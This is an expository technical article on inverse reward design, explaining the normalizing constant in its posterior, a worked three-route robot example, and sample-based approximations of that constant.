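# Approximating the normalizing constant in inverse reward design

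## Inverse reward design and the integral in its posterior

Inverse reward design is a method that uses the reward function a designer wrote for a robot or other artificial agent to infer what she wants. A reward function scores what the agent does, and the agent acts to maximize its total score. Designers often write a function that leaves out something they care about. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat the written function as evidence about the intended one and use Bayes' rule to compute how probable each possible intention is.

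The resulting formula contains an integral over all the reward functions the designer could have written. Nobody can compute that integral exactly except in very small problems. Every working version of the method replaces it with an approximation that takes less computation, and the choice of approximation changes which intentions receive high probability.

### A designer who never thought of lava

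Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a story. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly, and she expects the terrain to be grass and dirt paths. She trains a classifier to recognise the terrain and writes a reward that favours reaching the target and avoiding grass. Rob then encounters lava, which the classifier has never seen, so the classifier's output is meaningless, and so is the reward computed from it. Rob will drive into the lava if that reward happens to be high.

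Inverse reward design distinguishes the true reward, which Alice wants optimized, from the proxy reward, which she wrote down. The true reward would penalize lava. Alice chose the proxy with the training environment in mind, and that environment had no lava. Rob would take the same path there whether or not the reward penalized lava, so the lack of a lava penalty in Alice's proxy is no evidence that she didn't want one.

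The mismatch is still a problem. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from a designer whose preferences are too complex to write down exactly. They note that she can typically fix any particular failure once someone has identified it, but can't list all the failures beforehand.

### Decision processes and feature counts

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps before the process ends. A policy specifies the agent's action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state and step. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. Planning is finding a good policy for a given reward function,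 and a planning solve is one such computation for one reward function in one environment.

Inverse reward design mostly works with linear rewards. Each trajectory ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on dirt, the number on grass, and whether the run reached the target. The reward of the trajectory is w·φ(ξ), the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight in the list w. With weights of −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and +20 for the target, a run with six steps on dirt and one on grass that ends at the target has a reward of 11.

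The feature counts φ of a reward function are the expected totals of each feature over the behaviour that the reward produces in the training environment. They are averages because policies and environments can be random. Alice's proxy reward has weights w̃ and produces feature counts φ̃. Her true reward has weights w, so Rob's behaviour under the proxy is worth w·φ̃ to her.

### The designer model

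Alice's own task is to choose, from the set of rewards available to her (the proxy space), one that makes Rob behave well in the training environment. The inverse problem runs the other way. Rob has the training environment, the proxy space, a model of how Alice expected him to plan, and the proxy she picked. The true weights w are unknown. To connect the two, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment:

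P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

The parameter β sets how reliably the designer picks proxies that produce good behaviour. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β approaches infinity she picks only among the best. If one proxy's behaviour is worth one unit more to her than another's, she is e^β times as likely to choose it, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 5.

The proxy weights enter this formula only through the behaviour they produce, which depends on the planner. The 2017 model uses a noisy planner, which follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses an optimal planner instead. Doubling every proxy weight brings the noisy planner's behaviour closer to optimal for the proxy but does not change the optimal planner's behaviour.

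Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that requires the fewest assumptions, for a person whose choices are on average within ε of the best available. A larger ε means a smaller β. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this form, applying it to demonstrations and to a person switching a robot off.

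The model treats the designer's mistakes as noise, with no systematic bias, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list among its limits. It also requires a prior that gives some weight to a fair approximation of the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, for example, probably no linear reward would come close to what Alice wants. The modeller also has to choose the proxy space, and can get it wrong because nobody observes the set of options the designer chose from. Jeon and colleagues warn of this problem for every kind of feedback where the person's options are implicit.

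### From the model to the posterior

The sign ∝ hides a division. Probabilities over all the proxies must add up to one, so the exponential has to be divided by its own total. Let v stand for any proxy Alice could have written and φ_v for the feature counts it produces. The total is

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ_v) dv

with the integral running over the whole proxy space. This is the normalizing constant, and the designer model in full is P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior P(w) and divides by P(w̃), the overall probability of seeing this proxy:

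P(w | w̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / [ Z̃(w) P(w̃) ]

The exponential in the numerator measures how good the behaviour from Alice's proxy would be if w were what she wanted. Z̃(w) integrates the same quantity over all the proxies she could have chosen. If the behaviour from every proxy scores highly under w, a high score for Alice's proxy therefore does little to raise the posterior probability of w.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that listeners make a similar inference in conversation. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have used the word. This inference depends on a sentence the speaker didn't say, in the same way that Z̃(w) depends on proxies the designer didn't write.

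The lava case follows from the formula. No behaviour in the training environment touches lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every φ_v. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and the integral, and drops out. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, and Rob learns nothing about lava from Alice's proxy. A planner that guards against the worst plausible weights will then avoid lava.

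### Two constants, one of which cancels

The posterior's denominator contains two quantities that newcomers tend to confuse. The evidence, P(w̃), averages the designer model over all candidate true rewards, so for a given proxy it is the same for every w. Z̃(w) averages over proxies, and its value depends on w.

The difference matters because people use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample from posteriors, and this method needs a distribution's formula only up to a constant factor. From a current candidate w, the sampler proposes a random change to w′, then moves or stays depending on the ratio of the two posterior values. After enough steps, the fraction of time it has spent in each region of candidates roughly matches that region's posterior probability.

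When proposals are as likely in one direction as in the other, the ratio is

a = [ exp(β w′·φ̃) P(w′) ] / [ exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) ] × Z̃(w) / Z̃(w′)

and the sampler moves with probability a, or with certainty if a exceeds one. The evidence sat above and below the line and has gone. The normalizing constant is still there, at two different arguments, and Park and Haran (2017), in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*, locate the whole difficulty in this step. One might hope to choose the proposals so cleverly that the leftover ratio cancels as well. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, considered that and found that such proposals would be hard to construct without already knowing the constant. They also think "constant" is a misleading word for something that varies with the unknown, and would rather borrow "partition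 function" from physics.

Simulating data from known parameters is easier than inferring the parameters from data. Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, trace this contrast back to the 1953 paper that introduced this kind of sampler. They illustrate it with the Ising model, in which each of many interacting particles has one of two possible spins. With 300 particles the normalizing sum has more than 2 × 10^90 terms, but simulating the particles at fixed parameters never requires it, because the constant cancels in the ratio. The constant becomes a problem only when someone tries to infer the parameters from observed particles. Similarly, a program could simulate the proxies Alice would write for a known w without computing Z̃(w), although it would still have to plan for each proxy it tried. When it infers w from the proxy she did write,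 the constant no longer cancels.

Some reward-learning methods leave out the normalizing constant. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show how this can go wrong with a robot arm that learns how to hold a cup. The person wants the cup either horizontal or vertical, with both equally likely beforehand, and shows the robot one angle. In their example, the "horizontal" reward ranges from about −13 to −5, and the "vertical" reward from about −1.6 to 0. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, their formula at β = 1 gives "horizontal" a probability of about 95% with the constant, but only about 3% without it. The robot would then learn the wrong task from a perfect demonstration, because even the highest "horizontal" reward is lower than the lowest "vertical" reward.

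Leaving the constant out is harmless only if it has the same value for every candidate. For linear rewards with weight vectors of length one, Hoegerman and Losey say this holds when the feature vectors form a sphere centred at zero. That condition seems slightly too strict, since a solid ball with its features spread evenly in every direction would also work. Real tasks rarely have such symmetry.

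### A planning problem inside the integral

This integral is especially hard to compute because each evaluation of its integrand requires solving a planning problem. Computing exp(β w·φ_v) for a proxy v requires the feature counts φ_v, which depend on how a robot with reward v would behave in the training environment. A crude grid with ten values for each weight requires 10,000 planning solves with four features, and 10^50 with the 50 features used in the harder version of the 2017 experiment.

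Because φ_v does not depend on w, a program that has solved for a proxy can score the same behaviour under any candidate true reward with one multiplication per feature. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) therefore store sample trajectories for each proxy and reuse them across candidates. They also observe that computing the evidence, which integrates over true rewards, requires no planning beyond that already done for Z̃(w). The computation is slow because there are many proxies to solve for.

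Statisticians call posteriors of this kind doubly intractable. Murray and colleagues (2006) used the term for posteriors where a sampler would need infinitely many steps to be exact and each step requires an infeasible computation. *A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) explains that the likelihood's normalizing constant cannot be computed, and that the posterior's normalizing constant, the evidence, usually cannot be either. The defining feature is that the likelihood's constant is uncomputable and depends on the unknown quantity being inferred.

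The reward-design literature uses the term "doubly intractable" more loosely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Ratner and colleagues both introduce it when they mention the planning problem inside the integrand, as if planning were the second intractability. Planning is an additional difficulty. If Alice had a continuous, many-dimensional proxy space, her posterior would generally remain doubly intractable even if planning were instantaneous. If she had only five proxies and a planner that took a day to run, Z̃(w) would be a sum of five terms that she could compute within a week.

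### Rewards she could have written, trajectories she could have shown

Inverse reward design is related to an older problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a reward from demonstrations. In that setting, Alice would steer Rob to the target herself, and Rob would infer which rewards make that route a good one. Jeon and colleagues write both problems as a single formula that takes two inputs, the set of options the person chose from and a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. For demonstrations, the options are trajectories, and the rule leaves them unchanged because they are already behaviour. For proxy rewards, the options are reward functions, and the rule is to plan with the chosen one.

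Both methods have a normalizing constant that varies with w, and both posteriors can be doubly intractable. With demonstrations, the constant is a sum over every trajectory the person could have shown. Each term takes little compute, because the program only has to add up the rewards along a path it already has, but there are many terms. Four possible moves at each of 20 steps make about a trillion action sequences. With proxies, the sum is over the reward functions the designer could have chosen, and each new term requires solving a planning problem.

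The two sums also weigh behaviour differently. A sum over trajectories includes aimless ones, such as a robot circling on the lawn until time runs out, whereas a sum over proxies with an optimal planner includes circling only if some reward in the proxy space makes it optimal. The sum over proxies also counts a sensible route once for each reward that leads to it.

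## What the constant does, worked out exactly in a small example

If Alice expects Rob to plan optimally, Z̃(w) is simpler than the integral suggests. Many different proxies lead Rob to the same behaviour and so have the same integrand. When the training environment allows finitely many behaviours, the proxies fall into groups, one for each behaviour, and the integral becomes a finite sum:

Z̃(w) = Σ_k μ_k exp(β w·φ_k)

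Here φ_k are the feature counts of behaviour k, and the share μ_k is the fraction of the proxy space that makes behaviour k optimal. The shares add up to one, so Z̃(w) is a weighted average of the exponentials. (Measuring the proxy space in other units would multiply Z̃(w) by the same factor for every w, and such a factor cancels in the posterior.)

### Three routes to the target

Suppose the training environment offers Rob three routes to the target. Alice's proxy consists of two penalties, d for each dirt step and g for each grass step. The proxy space is the unit square, with all pairs of values between 0 and 1 equally available. A route's reward is minus its total penalty, so the optimal planner takes the route with the smallest total penalty.

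| Route | Dirt steps | Grass steps | Total cost | Cheapest when | Share μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6d | g is more than 2d | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2d + 2g | g is between d and 2d | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4g | g is less than d | 0.5 |

The conditions come from comparing the routes' costs. Route A beats B when 6d is less than 2d + 2g, that is, when g is more than 2d, and it then beats C as well. The points in the unit square that meet this condition form a triangle with area 0.25. Two routes tie for best only along the lines g = d and g = 2d, which have no area, so it doesn't matter how Rob breaks ties.

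*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* has a geometric account of why a behaviour gets any share at all.

The 2018 paper treats each behaviour's feature counts as a point in space. An optimal behaviour lies on the boundary of the set of achievable points, where the weight vector is perpendicular to that boundary. Routes A, B and C are the points (6, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), and B contributes to Z̃(w) because it lies below the straight line from A to C. If B had three grass steps instead of two, it would lie above the line, no proxy would make it optimal, and it would drop out of Z̃(w).

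The finite sum depends on the planner being optimal. Under the noisy planner of the 2017 model, a proxy with costs of 0.2 and 0.8 sends Rob along A about 63% of the time, and doubling both costs raises that to about 82%. Nearly every proxy therefore has its own feature counts, and the integral no longer reduces to a sum over a few groups. Even with an optimal planner, the sum is mostly useful for understanding the constant, because a realistic environment can have an enormous number of behaviours, and with many features each share is the volume of a high-dimensional region with many faces.

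### The exact posterior

Alice writes a proxy that produces route A, such as one with costs of 0.3 for dirt and 0.9 for grass. Any other proxy that produces A would lead to the same inference. Let β = 2, and suppose Rob starts with three equally likely candidates for the true reward. Their costs for dirt and grass are (0.2, 0.8) for the grass-averse one, (0.1, 0.1) for the low-cost one, and (0.8, 0.2) for the dirt-averse one.

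For the grass-averse candidate, the routes cost 1.2, 2.0 and 3.2. Its numerator is exp(−2 × 1.2) = 0.0907, and its constant is

Z̃ = 0.25 × exp(−2.4) + 0.25 × exp(−4.0) + 0.5 × exp(−6.4) = 0.0281

The ratio of the two is 3.23. The same arithmetic for the other candidates gives:

| Candidate (dirt, grass) | Cost of A, B, C | Numerator | Z̃(w) | Ratio | Exact posterior | Posterior without Z̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
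| Grass-averse (0.2, 0.8) | 1.2, 2.0, 3.2 | 0.0907 | 0.0281 | 3.23 | 0.815 | 0.231 |
| Low-cost (0.1, 0.1) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3012 | 0.4123 | 0.73 | 0.184 | 0.768 |
| Dirt-averse (0.8, 0.2) | 4.8, 2.0, 0.8 | 0.00007 | 0.1055 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The ratio compares Alice with someone who picks proxies at random. If she is grass-averse, she is 3.23 times as likely as a random picker to write a proxy that produces A. A random picker does so a quarter of the time, so a grass-averse Alice does so about 81% of the time, compared with about 18% for a low-cost Alice.

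### Why cheap rewards win without the constant

Leaving out Z̃(w) reverses the ranking of the two leading candidates. The low-cost reward gets 77% of the probability, although it assigns A a higher cost than any other route. It ranks first because it assigns every route a low cost. A's cost is 0.6, half its cost under the grass-averse reward.

With the constant, a candidate gains nothing by raising the reward of every trajectory, an effect that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call calibration. Under the low-cost reward, route A scores 0.301, below the average of 0.412 over the proxy space. Under the grass-averse reward it scores 0.091, which is above the average of 0.028.

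The extreme case is a candidate with zero cost for both terrains. Its numerator is exp(0) = 1, the highest value any candidate in the unit square can reach, so without Z̃ it always scores highest. With Z̃, its ratio is 1/1, the same as a random picker's, which is correct for a designer who doesn't care which route Rob takes.

Omitting Z̃(w) also discards information about grass. Route A has no grass steps, so the numerator, exp(−12d), doesn't depend on g. If Rob replaced his three candidates with a uniform prior over the unit square and left out Z̃(w), he would conclude that d is small, averaging about 0.08, but his beliefs about g would not change. Yet Alice's proxy sends him on a six-step detour that avoids all grass. He can learn about grass from that choice only by comparing it with the routes he didn't take, which appear only in Z̃(w).

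### Adding the same features to every route

Calibration has an exact mathematical form. Dividing the numerator and the constant by exp(β w·φ̃) gives the designer model in terms of differences alone:

P(w̃ | w) = 1 / Σ_k μ_k exp(β w·(φ_k − φ̃))

Adding a constant vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every behaviour doesn't change the posterior. Each φ_k becomes φ_k + φ₀ and φ̃ becomes φ̃ + φ₀, so every difference stays the same. The shares also stay the same, because every behaviour's reward under a proxy v changes by the same amount, v·φ₀, and the best behaviour is still the best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this result for the exact constant in the first proposition of their 2017 paper. They take the factor exp(β w·φ₀) out of the integral and cancel it against the same factor in the numerator, which also covers their noisy planner.

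Suppose somebody lays a strip of lawn in front of the target, so that every route gains one grass step. Alice's choice between the routes doesn't change, and the exact posterior for the grass-averse candidate stays at 0.815. Without Z̃, that candidate's posterior falls from 0.231 to 0.069, and the other candidate, which penalizes grass less, rises to 0.931. This happens because the extra grass counts against the grass-averse candidate, even though Alice couldn't avoid that grass.

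The result requires adding the same vector to every route's total. Adding a vector to the features of each *step* changes the totals by different amounts when routes differ in length. If every step counted one extra unit of grass, A would have counts (6, 6) and B would have (2, 6). B would then always score better than A, whose share would fall to zero. The 2017 model avoids this problem by using a fixed horizon, which gives every trajectory the same number of steps. The developers of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, warn users about environments where an episode ends once a condition is met, such as reaching a goal. Rob's three routes form such an environment unless he waits at the target until a fixed time and the waiting steps count too.

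### From a careless designer to a perfect one

At β = 0 every exponential equals one, so the numerator and Z̃(w) both equal one for every candidate. The posterior therefore equals the prior, because a designer who picks proxies at random reveals nothing about what she wants.

The formula in differences also gives the opposite limit, where β goes to infinity. If some behaviour in the proxy space is better than the observed one under w, its exponent is positive and grows with β, so the sum grows without bound and the probability of w goes to zero. If the observed behaviour is the single best one, every other term vanishes and only its own share μ remains, so the likelihood approaches 1/μ, which is 4 for route A. The limit is the same for every w that makes A the single best route, so the posterior becomes the prior restricted to those rewards.

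The limit is different when routes tie for best. Under costs of (0.3, 0.6), routes A and B both cost 1.8, and the likelihood approaches 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, half the limit for a reward under which A is strictly best. A continuous prior gives exact ties zero probability, but a short list of candidates might include one.

| β | Grass-averse | Low-cost | Dirt-averse | Grass-averse, without Z̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
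| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.723 | 0.267 | 0.010 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.184 | 0.0002 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.100 | below 0.0001 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.006 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The low-cost candidate loses probability slowly because, under it, A costs only 0.2 more than the other routes, so choosing A would be a small mistake. Without the constant, a larger β makes Rob more confident in the wrong answer. Hoegerman and Losey found the same pattern when they raised β in their cup example.

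They also prove that, for demonstrations, replacing the constant with its largest exponential becomes accurate as β goes to infinity, since that term eventually outweighs the rest. At moderate β the replacement can be inaccurate. In the three-route example at β = 2, it gives the grass-averse candidate 0.599 instead of 0.815, though that candidate still ranks first.

### The feasible set

In inverse reinforcement learning, the rewards that remain in the limit of infinite β are called the feasible set, which contains all rewards consistent with the observed behaviour. For an optimal demonstrator, these are the rewards that make the behaviour optimal. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates a result by Ng and Russell from 2000 that, for linear rewards, this set is an intersection of half-spaces, each of which requires the observed choice to be at least as good as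 one alternative. In the example, the comparison with B requires g ≥ 2d and the comparison with C requires g ≥ 1.5d. The second inequality is redundant because any pair of costs that satisfies the first also satisfies it.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* measures the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the feasible set. With a uniform prior on the unit square, Rob's feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1). Its area of 0.25 equals the share of route A, because each share is the volume of a feasible set in the proxy space. The average penalty over the triangle is 1/6 for dirt and 2/3 for grass. If Alice were perfectly reliable, Rob would therefore believe that the average penalty for grass is four times that for dirt.

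Averages of this kind can have a simple closed form. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) showed this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* for rewards that assign a separate number to every state-action pair. They want to transfer an expert's behaviour to a new environment, where different rewards in the feasible set lead to different policies. They choose the policy with the smallest expected loss, averaged over the set, and prove that planning with the average reward produces it.

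Lazzati and Metelli first had to decide which rewards to average over. They show that a uniform distribution over all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies. In their counterexample, which has two states and two actions, one of the four deterministic policies is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards as the discount factor approaches one. They therefore change the shape of the region so that every deterministic policy gets an equal volume. For an optimal expert, the average over the feasible part of that region can be computed without sampling rewards. After rescaling, it is 1 for the action the expert takes in each state she visits and 0 for the other actions there.

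Alice's proxy space has the same bias. The uniform square gives route C twice the share of A or B. If each route had a one-third share, the grass-averse candidate's posterior at β = 2 would be 0.765 instead of 0.815. Treating the proxies as equally likely still favours some behaviours, although the choice stops mattering as β grows and the surviving candidates approach the same likelihood.

Lazzati and Metelli's closed form does not transfer directly to inverse reward design. It requires that the reward of each state and action can be set separately, but Rob's rewards have one weight per terrain, shared by every cell of that terrain. Planning with an average also discards the uncertainty that Rob is supposed to use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward under the posterior amounts to planning with its mean, so they plan for the worst reward in a sample instead.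 If positive and negative lava weights of the same size are equally likely, the average is zero, and a robot that plans with the average will walk straight across the lava.

### What training cannot distinguish

Some directions in the space of weights stay uncertain however reliable Alice is. Suppose adding u to the weights w changes the reward of every available behaviour by the same amount, so that u·(φ_k − φ̃) = 0 for each k. Then every term of the formula in differences is the same for w + u as for w. The two rewards therefore have the same likelihood at any β, and their relative probability stays the same as in the prior.

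The missing lava is the simplest case, with u pointing along the lava weight. A feature that is present can drop out too. All three routes reach the target exactly once, so the reward for reaching it drops out, which is why the example could omit it. Rob can't tell from Alice's proxy whether she values the target at 5 or at 50.

When two features always coincide in training, the likelihood does not determine how weight is divided between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot two sensors that both identified terrain correctly in the training environment. Suppose each sensor contributes its own grass count. The two counts are equal on every route, so only the sum of their weights affects the likelihood. Grass penalties of 0.8 on one sensor and 0 on the other fit Alice's proxy as well as 0.4 on each, or 0 and 0.8. Rob learns about the sum, but how he divides it depends only on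 the prior. The division matters when the sensors disagree, as in the test environment of the 2017 paper, where lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that considered both interpretations of the reward had a reason to avoid the lava.

The absent feature and the coinciding features drop out of both the numerator and the constant. Rob would stay uncertain about lava even if he left out Z̃, so his avoiding lava is weak evidence that he has approximated Z̃ well. But the reward for reaching the target contributes the same factor to the numerator and to Z̃(w), and the two have to cancel. Without the constant, Rob would conclude that the target is as valuable as his prior allows.

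*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out such blind spots for many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of it. One of its theorems concerns experts who choose noisily, with better actions more likely. Even a complete record of such an expert's trajectories does not constrain the reward of transitions that are unreachable in the training environment, such as those into lava.

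They also found a less obvious gap, which arises when an action can lead to several next states. The expert's behaviour then depends only on the action's average reward over those states. Suppose a step onto a wet path succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a slip. Rewards of +1 for success and −1 for a slip average 0, and so do rewards of −5 for success and +5 for a slip. If the path dries and slips become half as common, the averages become 0.5 and −2.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that such rearrangements can give an action *any* average reward in the new environment, provided its transition probabilities have changed. Their proof requires rewards that can depend freely on the next state. Defining the reward by a few terrain weights rules out most of these rearrangements, but the guarantee then depends on how well the features were chosen.

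More feedback from the same environment doesn't close these gaps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, so its method picks further environments whose constraints complement those already found. For Alice, a second training environment with a patch of ground where the two sensors disagree would give some routes unequal counts. The split between the sensors' weights would then affect the likelihood, so her proxy for that environment would be evidence about the split.

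## Estimating the constant from sampled proxies

The finite sum for Z̃(w) requires each route's share of the proxy space, which a program can't compute in a realistic environment. It can draw proxies at random instead. Each route then turns up roughly in proportion to its share, so an average over the draws approximates the integral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this approximation Sample-Z and took the idea from approximate Bayesian computation, a family of techniques that use simulations when the likelihood can't be computed.

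### Solving each proxy once

The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw N proxies from the proxy space.
2. Solve the planning problem for each one in the training environment, and store the feature counts φ_i of the resulting behaviour. Do the same for the observed proxy to get φ̃.
3. For any candidate true reward w, compute Ẑ(w) = Σ_i exp(β w·φ_i) from the stored counts.
4. Give the candidate a posterior score of exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Ẑ(w), which a Markov chain sampler can use to accept or reject it.

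The program does all its planning before it evaluates any candidates. With 1,000 sampled proxies and four features, it runs 1,001 planning solves, and each candidate then takes about 4,000 multiplications and 1,000 exponentials. If it planned again for every candidate in a chain of 100,000 steps, it would need 100 million solves.

The stored counts stay valid if the modeller changes β or the prior, but not if she changes the training environment or the planner. Adding a feature also causes a problem, which He and Dragan (2021) had to allow for in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. Their robot proposes new training environments to a designer, who revises her reward and sometimes adds a feature. They then rerun the inference on all the earlier proxies, integrating over a proxy space with one more dimension. Proxies sampled before the change have no weight for the new feature, so they cover only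 a slice of that space.

Ratner and colleagues use the plainest version of the estimate:

Ẑ(w) = (1/N) Σ_i exp(β R(ξ_i; w))

Here ξ_i is the optimal trajectory for sampled proxy i, and R(ξ_i; w) is its reward under w. For linear rewards, this is w·φ_i. For nonlinear rewards, a program has to store the trajectories, or enough about them to recompute their rewards. Ratner and colleagues assume that the proxy weights lie in the unit hypercube, the many-dimensional version of Alice's unit square. Its volume is one, so the average estimates the integral without rescaling. The factor 1/N is the same for every candidate and cancels in the posterior, so their average and the sum in step 3 give the same posterior.

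The distribution the program samples from is part of the model, because it determines the shares. An optimal planner's behaviour depends only on the direction of Alice's weights, so Rob could draw that direction uniformly, as an angle between 0° and 90°, instead of drawing points from the square. Route A's share would then rise from 0.25 to 0.295, B's would fall to 0.205, and the exact posterior of the grass-averse candidate would be 0.796 instead of 0.815. More samples wouldn't remove this difference, because the estimates under the two distributions converge to different posteriors.

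With several training environments, the program solves each sampled proxy in each environment, so ten environments need ten times as many solves. How it combines the stored counts depends on what the designer did. If she wrote a separate proxy for each environment, as in the method of Ratner and colleagues, each environment has its own likelihood and its own constant, and the program multiplies the likelihoods. If she wrote one proxy for all of them, He and Dragan put the total reward across environments into a single exponential. Writing φ_i,e for the counts of proxy i in environment e, the estimate becomes

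Ẑ(w) = Σ_i exp(β Σ_e w·φ_i,e)

This is smaller than the product of the separate sums, because that product also includes terms that pair one proxy for the first environment with a different proxy for the second. A designer limited to one reward function could not have chosen such a pair.

### A sample that misses the observed route

Suppose Rob draws four proxies from the unit square, and they produce routes B, C, C and C. None of them produces A, the route that Alice's proxy produces. Four draws all miss A with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

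At β = 2, the sum for the grass-averse candidate is 0.0183 for route B plus three times 0.0017 for route C, or 0.0233. Its numerator is 0.0907, so the ratio is 3.89. The low-cost candidate has a ratio of 0.3012/1.7973 = 0.168, and the dirt-averse candidate's ratio is almost zero. The grass-averse candidate therefore gets a posterior of 0.959, well above the exact 0.815, because Rob has compared Alice's choice only with routes that a grass-averse designer would dislike. This makes her choice look like stronger evidence of grass aversion than it was.

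The error is worse for more extreme candidates. If the true reward has costs of 0 for dirt and 1 for grass, route A has a cost of 0 and the numerator is 1. The sum over the sample B, C, C, C is 0.0193, which gives a ratio of 52. A sample in exact proportion to the shares (A, B, C, C) would give 0.98. Doubling the grass cost or β raises the ratio from B, C, C, C to about 3,000, while the ratio from A, B, C, C stays just below 1.

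If no sampled proxy produces behaviour as good as the observed behaviour under w, every term in the sum shrinks relative to the numerator as w is scaled up, and only the range of the prior limits the ratio of the numerator to the sum. A sampler that uses this estimate will drift towards the corner of the prior where the observed behaviour looks best compared with the few sampled alternatives. With a flat prior over an unbounded range of w, the estimated posterior would not have a finite integral.

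### Adding the candidate's own behaviour

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add one term to the sum. For each candidate w, they also solve for the behaviour that w itself would produce in the training environment, with feature counts φ_w:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ_i exp(β w·φ_i)

They give no derivation for this candidate term, and say only that they found empirically that it helped. It should help when the planner is optimal, because the behaviour φ_w is then the best available under w, so w·φ_w is at least as large as w·φ̃. The candidate term alone is therefore at least as large as the numerator, and the ratio exp(β w·φ̃)/Ẑ(w) cannot exceed 1, whichever proxies the sample contains.

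In the example, the grass-averse candidate's own best route is A, which the sample lacked. The extra term adds 0.0907, so the constant rises from 0.0233 to 0.1140 and the ratio falls from 3.89 to 0.796. The low-cost candidate's best routes are B and C, which the sample already contained, so its constant rises by only a quarter. The grass-averse posterior falls from 0.959 to 0.856. For the candidate with costs of 0 and 1, the ratio falls from 52 to 0.98.

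The guarantee is weaker under the noisy planner of the 2017 model, because a noisy planner with reward w doesn't reliably do what is best for w. For example, if a candidate penalizes dirt by 0.1 and grass by 0.4, and Alice's proxy penalizes them by 0.2 and 0.8, the two rank the routes identically, but the proxy's larger numbers make the noisy planner follow A more often. The proxy therefore produces better behaviour under the candidate reward than the candidate reward itself does, and the numerator exceeds the candidate term by about 25% at β = 2. The noisy planner's expected reward still falls short of the best by at most the logarithm of the number of trajectories, so the ratio can't exceed that number raised to the power β. This limit is 9 for three routes at β = 2, but it is too large to be useful for a trillion trajectories.

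The candidate term also removes the algorithm's main advantage, which is that it can reuse the stored proxies for every candidate. Because φ_w is specific to one candidate, the sampler has to solve a new planning problem at every step. A chain of 100,000 steps with 1,000 sampled proxies needs about 101,000 solves instead of 1,001. The sampler avoids the extra solves only if all the candidates come from a list that the program has already solved.

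It also matters that the term is added to a sum, where it counts as one proxy among N + 1 and its influence fades as N grows. With 400 sampled proxies in exact proportion to the shares, the grass-averse posterior is within 0.001 of the true value. If the candidate term were instead added at full weight to the average of Ratner and colleagues, the constant would tend to Z̃(w) plus its own largest exponential, even with unlimited samples, and the grass-averse posterior would settle at 0.686.

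### Three printed versions of the formula

The formula above is equation 3 of the 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and its extra term differs across three versions of the text. One version of the preprint, apparently the earliest, has w·φ_w, without the exponential or β. The NeurIPS proceedings have exp(w·φ_w), still without β. Another version of the preprint has exp(β w·φ_w).

The bare term cannot be right, because it can make the constant negative, and dividing by a negative constant gives a negative probability. Rewards in the example are minus the costs, so the grass-averse candidate's extra term is −1.2 and its constant is −1.2 + 0.0233 = −1.18. The dirt-averse candidate's constant is −0.18.

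The bare term also breaks the invariance that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for the exact constant. If every behaviour gains the same features φ₀, the factor exp(β w·φ₀) cancels only if every term in the sum has it. The bare term instead changes by w·φ₀, so the posterior shifts even though Alice's choice between the routes has not changed.

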